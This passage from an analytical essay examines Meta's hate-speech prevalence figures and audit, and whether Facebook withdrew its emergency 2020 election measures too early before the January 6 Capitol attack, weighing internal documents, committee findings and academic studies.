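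In May 2022, EY published its opinion that Meta's controls were suitably designed and that the company had calculated its figures fairly, in all material respects. Meta (2022) listed the controls that EY assessed, which covered the collection, processing, aggregation and reporting of data. For example, Meta computed each figure at least twice and investigated any difference greater than 0.1 percent.

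But EY expressly gave no assurance about Meta's policies or how the company identified and labelled violations. It also did not examine Meta's description of its double review of samples. The audit is therefore good evidence that Meta added up its labels correctly at the end of 2021, but it does not show whether the labels were right. EY also warned that different but acceptable measurement techniques could produce materially different results.

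In *As Facebook claims it's cleaning up hate speech, hateful content is rampant*, written for Media Matters, Bhatnagar and Martiny (2021) tried to test Rosen's claim by searching Facebook. They found groups with names such as "WHITE LIVES MATTER", where users compared Black people to animals and threatened to kill people. These examples show failures of enforcement, but they can't show that the prevalence figure is wrong. At a prevalence of 0.05 percent, every billion views include 500,000 of hate speech, so anyone who searches for it will find many examples. To refute the figure, outsiders would have had to label a random sample of views, which only Facebook could draw. The expert group had recommended in 2019 that Facebook release anonymised data behind its figures, and the company said it was exploring how to do so.

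CBS News reported that when 60 Minutes asked the SEC about Haugen's complaints in October 2021, the agency said it does not comment on whether an investigation exists.

### Is the figure still comparable?

The rule behind the prevalence figure has changed since Rosen wrote. In January 2025 Meta loosened its hateful conduct policy, which now permits, for example, allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. It also refocused automated enforcement on illegal and severe violations, relying more on user reports for the rest. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) presents these changes as a way to allow more speech with fewer mistakes, and claims that Meta cut enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75 percent.

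Social Media Today, a trade news site, noted that proactive enforcement against hateful conduct fell significantly in the third quarter of 2025. It had argued in an earlier article that weaker enforcement means more harm. Meta's prevalence figures do not show the increase this would suggest. In its report on the first half of 2026, Meta described prevalence as consistent in most categories, naming nudity and graphic violence as the two exceptions.

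Steady prevalence alongside weaker enforcement has two possible explanations. Demotion may be the main thing limiting how much abuse people see, as Rosen's argument would imply, so that fewer deletions make little difference. Or users may see more abuse than before, some of which the looser rule no longer counts. Meta could distinguish between the two by labelling one sample under both the old rule and the new one.

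The labelling method is also changing. In March 2026 Meta announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to help measure prevalence, which had previously depended on human reviewers. A model that labels differently from people could change the figure even if users' feeds stayed the same, just as better training for reviewers did. The same percentage in 2021 and 2026 could therefore represent quite different amounts of abuse.

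## Did Facebook drop its emergency election measures too soon before January 6?

Facebook withdrew at least 34 of its 63 emergency measures after the 2020 election, starting about five weeks before the attack on the Capitol. It had some reason then to think the danger was passing, but its delay in restoring them is harder to defend. The danger grew again in late December, and Facebook left the measures off until rioters had broken into the building.

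### The charge and the answer

Haugen accused Facebook of dropping its emergency election measures "as soon as the election was over". She said the motive, in the words CBS News broadcast, was "to prioritize growth over safety".

Rosen described the measures as part of a longer plan and blamed the rioters and those who incited them. He said Facebook had introduced the measures because sudden surges of activity might overwhelm its normal enforcement. He said it had turned some off "responsibly and gradually" as warning signs, such as spikes in user reports, returned to earlier levels, and had left many in place until the inauguration on 20 January. Other election work on Rosen's list was also still running on 6 January, including the pause on political advertising and the election operations centre.

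Rosen's post answers the charge about timing but not the one about motive, since he does not mention growth. His point about responsibility also misses part of the criticism, because a company can have been careless even if the rioters are guilty of the riot. Investigators for the House committee on the attack made this argument in Just Security's *Insiders’ View of the January 6th Committee’s Social Media Investigation*, writing that platforms must guard against abuse of their services whether or not online activity directly causes violence.

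The same investigators worked on the main source for what Facebook switched off and when, the January 6th Committee's *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol*. It is a draft staff memo based on internal Facebook documents, company briefings and interviews with former employees, and it has a few misprinted dates. The committee left the 122-page draft out of its final report (Hendrix, 2023, *Read the January 6 Committee Social Media Report*). Dean Jackson, one of the investigators, said this was because the committee had decided to tell a story mostly about Trump (Hendrix, 2023, *Results of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation*). The committee's members therefore never endorsed the draft's findings, though leaving it out was not a judgment on its accuracy.

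### How the measures worked

Under one measure, Facebook demoted each post in proportion to a classifier's estimate of the chance that it was hate speech, so a 10 percent chance meant a 10 percent demotion. An employee called this "the most meaningful lever we've found to reduce hate speech prevalence", because it did not need a high confidence threshold. The employee estimated that software deleting posts at 95 percent precision catches about 1 percent of hate speech. To catch even 10 percent, Facebook would have to let precision fall below 25 percent, meaning that more than three in four of the posts it acted on would not be hate speech.

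Suppose 100 posts have a score of 0.25, so that 25 are hateful and 75 are not. Few companies would delete them all, but a small demotion does less damage. If each post would have drawn 1,000 views and a 25 percent demotion reduces that by a quarter, the demotion prevents 6,250 views of hate speech and 18,750 views of harmless posts. Facebook called its measures blunt because they also limited harmless posts in this way.

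Three other measures dealt with groups:

- Facebook froze comments on posts in groups where many of the comments were hateful or violent. Its classifiers were especially poor at finding such material in comments.
- It limited how many people one user could invite to a group. The new limit was 100 a day, and the old one may have been as high as 2,250.
- It stopped recommending political groups, which it called civic groups, and any group less than 21 days old. Its software could not reliably judge groups that new. Among the political groups it had been recommending, 14.6 percent of impressions were of groups it later took down, against 0.8 percent for other groups.

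The January 6th Committee's staff gave dates for these and for two measures that Facebook added after the vote.

| Measure | On from | Off from | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demotion in proportion to the score | 20 October (hate speech), 26 October (incitement) | 3 December | Back on until 25 January |
| Freeze on comments in hateful groups | Late October | 1 December | Back on until 29 January |
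| Limit on group invitations | Mid-October | 16 December | Back on, then off again |
| No recommendations of political groups | 20 October | Never | Permanent |
| Demotion of posts with voter-fraud keywords | 5 November | 30 November | Back on until 30 January, for other false claims |
| Demotion of low-quality news publishers | 7 November | 10 December | Back on from 13 January to 16 February |

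Haugen's "as soon as" is therefore too strong. Facebook was still adding measures in the week of the election, and the earliest withdrawal in the table came 27 days after the vote. The company had set 8 December as its target date for rolling them back. But Rosen's "some of them" is too weak, because Facebook withdrew more than half of the measures, at least 34 of 63. Up to 29 stayed on, which is enough to justify the claim that "many" did.

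The Associated Press article *Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, puts the number of withdrawn measures lower, at "as many as 22", citing an internal spreadsheet about Facebook's response to the riot. That spreadsheet may have covered only the measures Facebook considered on 6 January, whereas the committee's staff had a full list with dates.

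The sources conflict more sharply over the invitation limit. Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook*, an NPR story, reports that Facebook tightened the limit from 100 to 30 after the election and then kept it in place. The committee's staff wrote that Facebook withdrew it on 16 December. The staff are probably right, since they cite the internal list and a briefing from the company, though they also complained that they had received inconsistent information about the size of the limit.

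### Had the danger passed?

Facebook's measure of violence and incitement rose by as much as 45 percent in the days after the vote, but had returned to its pre-election level by the beginning of December. On 7 December the company's security team judged that the protests against the result were "losing momentum". Facebook also extended several measures against incitement more than once because staff were worried about comments. This fits Rosen's account that Facebook followed its signals.

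The signals had gaps, however. Rosen gave user reports as an example, but Ryan Beiermeister, who oversaw Facebook's work on abusive groups, had warned colleagues before the election that the most worrying groups produced very few reports. Beiermeister said the members were like-minded and so had little to complain about. A fall in reports would therefore reveal little about such groups.

A fall in violent posts also doesn't show that false claims about the election were fading, yet the voter-fraud demotion was the first measure in the table that Facebook dropped. Facebook may have stopped tracking such claims. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), a study of false posts during the election, reprints in its supplement a passage on this from *Broken Code*, a book by the Journal's Jeff Horwitz. Horwitz writes that shortly after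 news organisations called the election on 7 November, Molly Cutler of Facebook told about fifteen executives that Zuckerberg had ordered an immediate end to the monitoring of attempts to delegitimise the result. The committee's staff found that employees did keep a regular list of the most-viewed false claims, but only for "situational awareness", because no rule prohibited the claims.

"Responsibly and gradually" is also a generous description of part of the rollback. On 8 December an employee noted that Facebook had switched off three measures too early "due to execution error". These were the comment freeze, the automatic closing of comment threads with a lot of violent incitement, and a block on groups renaming themselves with terms that cast doubt on the election. Facebook left all three off, reasoning that the mistake was "not likely to be obvious" and that reversing it was not worth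 the risk.

Facebook had also turned down Senator Richard Blumenthal's request to keep the measures until Georgia's Senate runoff on 5 January, the day before the attack. The company's leaders discussed the request on 3 December and held to their view that the measures were for national events, not state elections.

When Facebook withdrew its temporary measures, it could not have known what 6 January would become. According to the committee's staff, the date was not a major target for protesters until Trump's tweet of 19 December, which promised a "wild" protest in Washington. By then Facebook had withdrawn every measure in the table. It could have restored them before 6 January, as it did within hours once the attack began. Brian Fishman, who ran its policy on dangerous organisations, told the committee that he saw "really concerning" signals immediately after 1 January. On 5 January he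 asked for a crisis centre to be ready for the next day, but Facebook did not restore the measures before the attack.

In Facebook's defence, Riley (2021), in *In internal messages, Facebook staff faulted company over Jan. 6 insurrection*, notes that the violence surprised nearly everyone, including government officials. The committee's staff also found that law enforcement gave the platforms little clear warning. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone went further and told NPR that "the measures we did need remained in place well into February". That claim is hard to reconcile with the table, because several of the measures in force in late January were ones that Facebook had dropped in December and needed again.

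### Growth or politics?

The committee's investigators wrote in Just Security that they found little direct evidence of Facebook protecting its profits in the 2020 election, though they had expected to find it. People who wanted bold action were more likely to meet political resistance. For instance, two weeks after the vote, Joel Kaplan, the head of global policy, advised against rushing to announce that Trump would lose his exemption from fact-checking when he left office. Kaplan pointed out that Trump would almost immediately count as a repeat offender, and Facebook would then have to cut the reach of the Republican Party's effective leader.

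But this evidence mostly concerns Facebook's permanent rules and the exceptions to them. The same memo supports Haugen more on the emergency measures. Zuckerberg at first did not allow proportional demotion at full strength because of its effect on "meaningful social interactions", Facebook's main measure of engagement, and later permitted it only for emergencies. The investigators also wrote that Facebook ended the invitation limit because it hurt the growth of groups.

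The documents behind that last finding show that growth mattered to Facebook, but they can't show why it first lifted the lower limit on group invitations in December. In February 2021 the company's growth team "urgently" asked for an end to all the emergency measures on groups. An internal assessment found that lower invitation limits had reduced accepted invitations by 16 to 29 percent and the number of people joining groups by 3 to 5 percent. Facebook told the committee's staff that it completed this assessment in February, almost two months after it had first lifted the limit.

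Haugen also saw the breakup of Civic Integrity as a sign that Facebook thought the danger was over. Rosen announced it on 2 December, dividing the team's work among three other teams. Internal documents suggest another explanation, as managers had been discussing a reorganisation since the summer. In one email Rosen referred to the team's "rocky relationship" with the people who ran News Feed. The timing was still poor, because Facebook was dispersing the team that had designed the measures in the same week that it began to withdraw them.

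Samidh Chakrabarti, who led Civic Integrity, made the most damaging claim about Rosen personally. After returning from leave, Chakrabarti sent Facebook's human resources department a critical review of Rosen's leadership. According to the review, Rosen rejected a proposal for a working group to study the flood of posts delegitimising the election, because even studying the problem would "just create momentum and expectation for action". Chakrabarti thought the problem might be as serious as Russian interference had been in 2016.

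This account is Chakrabarti's recollection alone, and he and Rosen had been in conflict. Rosen had written in a performance review that Chakrabarti needed to have "zero drama" in dealings with other teams. Fishman's testimony supports part of the account, since he could not recall Facebook following up on Chakrabarti's request before 6 January, but he did not confirm the words attributed to Rosen.

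### The Stop the Steal groups

The first Stop the Steal group appeared on 4 November and lasted 22 hours and 23 minutes, gaining 361,292 members and more than 200,000 comments. Facebook removed it because of calls for violence, and copies appeared immediately. By the end of November there were 321 Stop the Steal groups, and Facebook had acted against 43 of them, or 13 percent.

That figure is low mainly because Facebook had no policy against falsely claiming that an election was stolen, so moderators had to wait for a group to collect enough violations of other kinds. Fishman wanted firmer action and told the committee that the groups shared members with militia pages Facebook had already removed. He also thought Facebook could not have banned election denial in general without silencing much of the political right.

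The groups' growth in November weakens both sides' arguments. It happened while the emergency measures were on, so the December rollback cannot have caused it, but it also shows that the measures did little to stop this movement. Facebook had stopped recommending political groups, but these groups spread by invitation, and 0.3 percent of their members sent 30 percent of the invitations. A limit on invitations blocked 400 people in the original group from sending more on 4 November and 250 the next day, though some organisers got around it by using several accounts.

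Rosen had anticipated this danger in August 2020, when he wrote to a colleague that some of the largest political groups were only a couple of weeks old and asked him to imagine such growth in October or November. He supported finding ways to slow it. Facebook then set up a task force and a system for reviewing risky groups, which led it to remove 400 of them by December.

An internal report of March 2021 examined why this had not been enough. Riley quotes its conclusion that an "early focus on individual violations made us miss the harm in the broader network". According to NPR, the report also acknowledged that Facebook "helped incite the Capitol Insurrection", which Stone rejected. Rosen published his post later on the day NPR's story appeared.

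### Would keeping the measures have mattered?

A Facebook spokeswoman told the Associated Press that stricter controls before 6 January would not have helped. Two studies from 2024 offer some evidence on what the measures did, but their findings about December seem to conflict.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess and colleagues gave randomly chosen users a feed in date order from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Users who kept the normal ranked feed saw a 40.9 percent smaller share of untrustworthy content than users with the date-ordered feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected in a 2024 letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, that Facebook's emergency measures had changed the ranked feed during those months. They used a separate Meta dataset to count views of links to more than a thousand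 news sources, and found that untrustworthy sources' share of those views was about 24 percent lower between 3 November and 8 March. They inferred that the emergency measures might account for a considerable part of the difference in the experiment. Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results.

If demoting low-quality publishers had caused the whole drop, the share should have risen again between 10 December, when Facebook stopped demoting them, and 13 January, when it resumed. A single figure for the four months can't show whether it did. Bagchi and colleagues also note that the exact timing and effects of most of the measures are not public.

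González-Bailón and colleagues, including Meta employees, studied the roughly 1 billion posts that US adults re-shared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. They had detailed data on the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 re-shares, of which fact-checkers had rated about 114,000 false. Daily views of these false posts fell from about 50 million in July to almost none just before the election. Views jumped the day after the vote, declined again in late November, and rose in December as Facebook withdrew its measures. The number of widely shared false posts increased about tenfold in early to mid-December.

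The two studies can both be right, because they count different things. Users started 89 percent of the false posts in the second study, and most posts by users contain no link, so a dataset of links to news sites would miss them. False posts passed between friends may therefore have surged in December even if untrustworthy news sites did not regain their audience.

González-Bailón and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the measures suppressed false posts and that withdrawing them allowed the increase. The timing in December supports this explanation, and there was no obvious reason for interest in false political posts to grow at that time of year. The explanation fits less well with the decline that began in July, months before most of the measures, and with the jump after the vote, when many were in force. The researchers call their results descriptive because they could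 not observe how much misinformation people were trying to spread. They asked Meta for details of the measures, but the company withheld them, saying that publishing them could make the measures less effective in future.

Even a proven effect on false posts would not explain the attack. Both studies measure what people saw on Facebook, and neither tracks whether those people went to Washington. The committee's staff came closer by examining the Facebook activity of more than 300 defendants. They found many calls for violence in the more than 1,700 groups that had at least one defendant as a member. But they did not compare the defendants with similar members of such groups who stayed at home. The defendants could also have found the same claims on television, on other sites and in Trump's own statements.

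Facebook may have been able to answer part of this question. It phased out its demotion of low-quality publishers, reducing it to 75 percent on 1 December, 50 percent on 3 December and 25 percent on 8 December. If those percentages were shares of users, the company could have compared people who had lost the measure with people who still had it, over the same days and the same news events.
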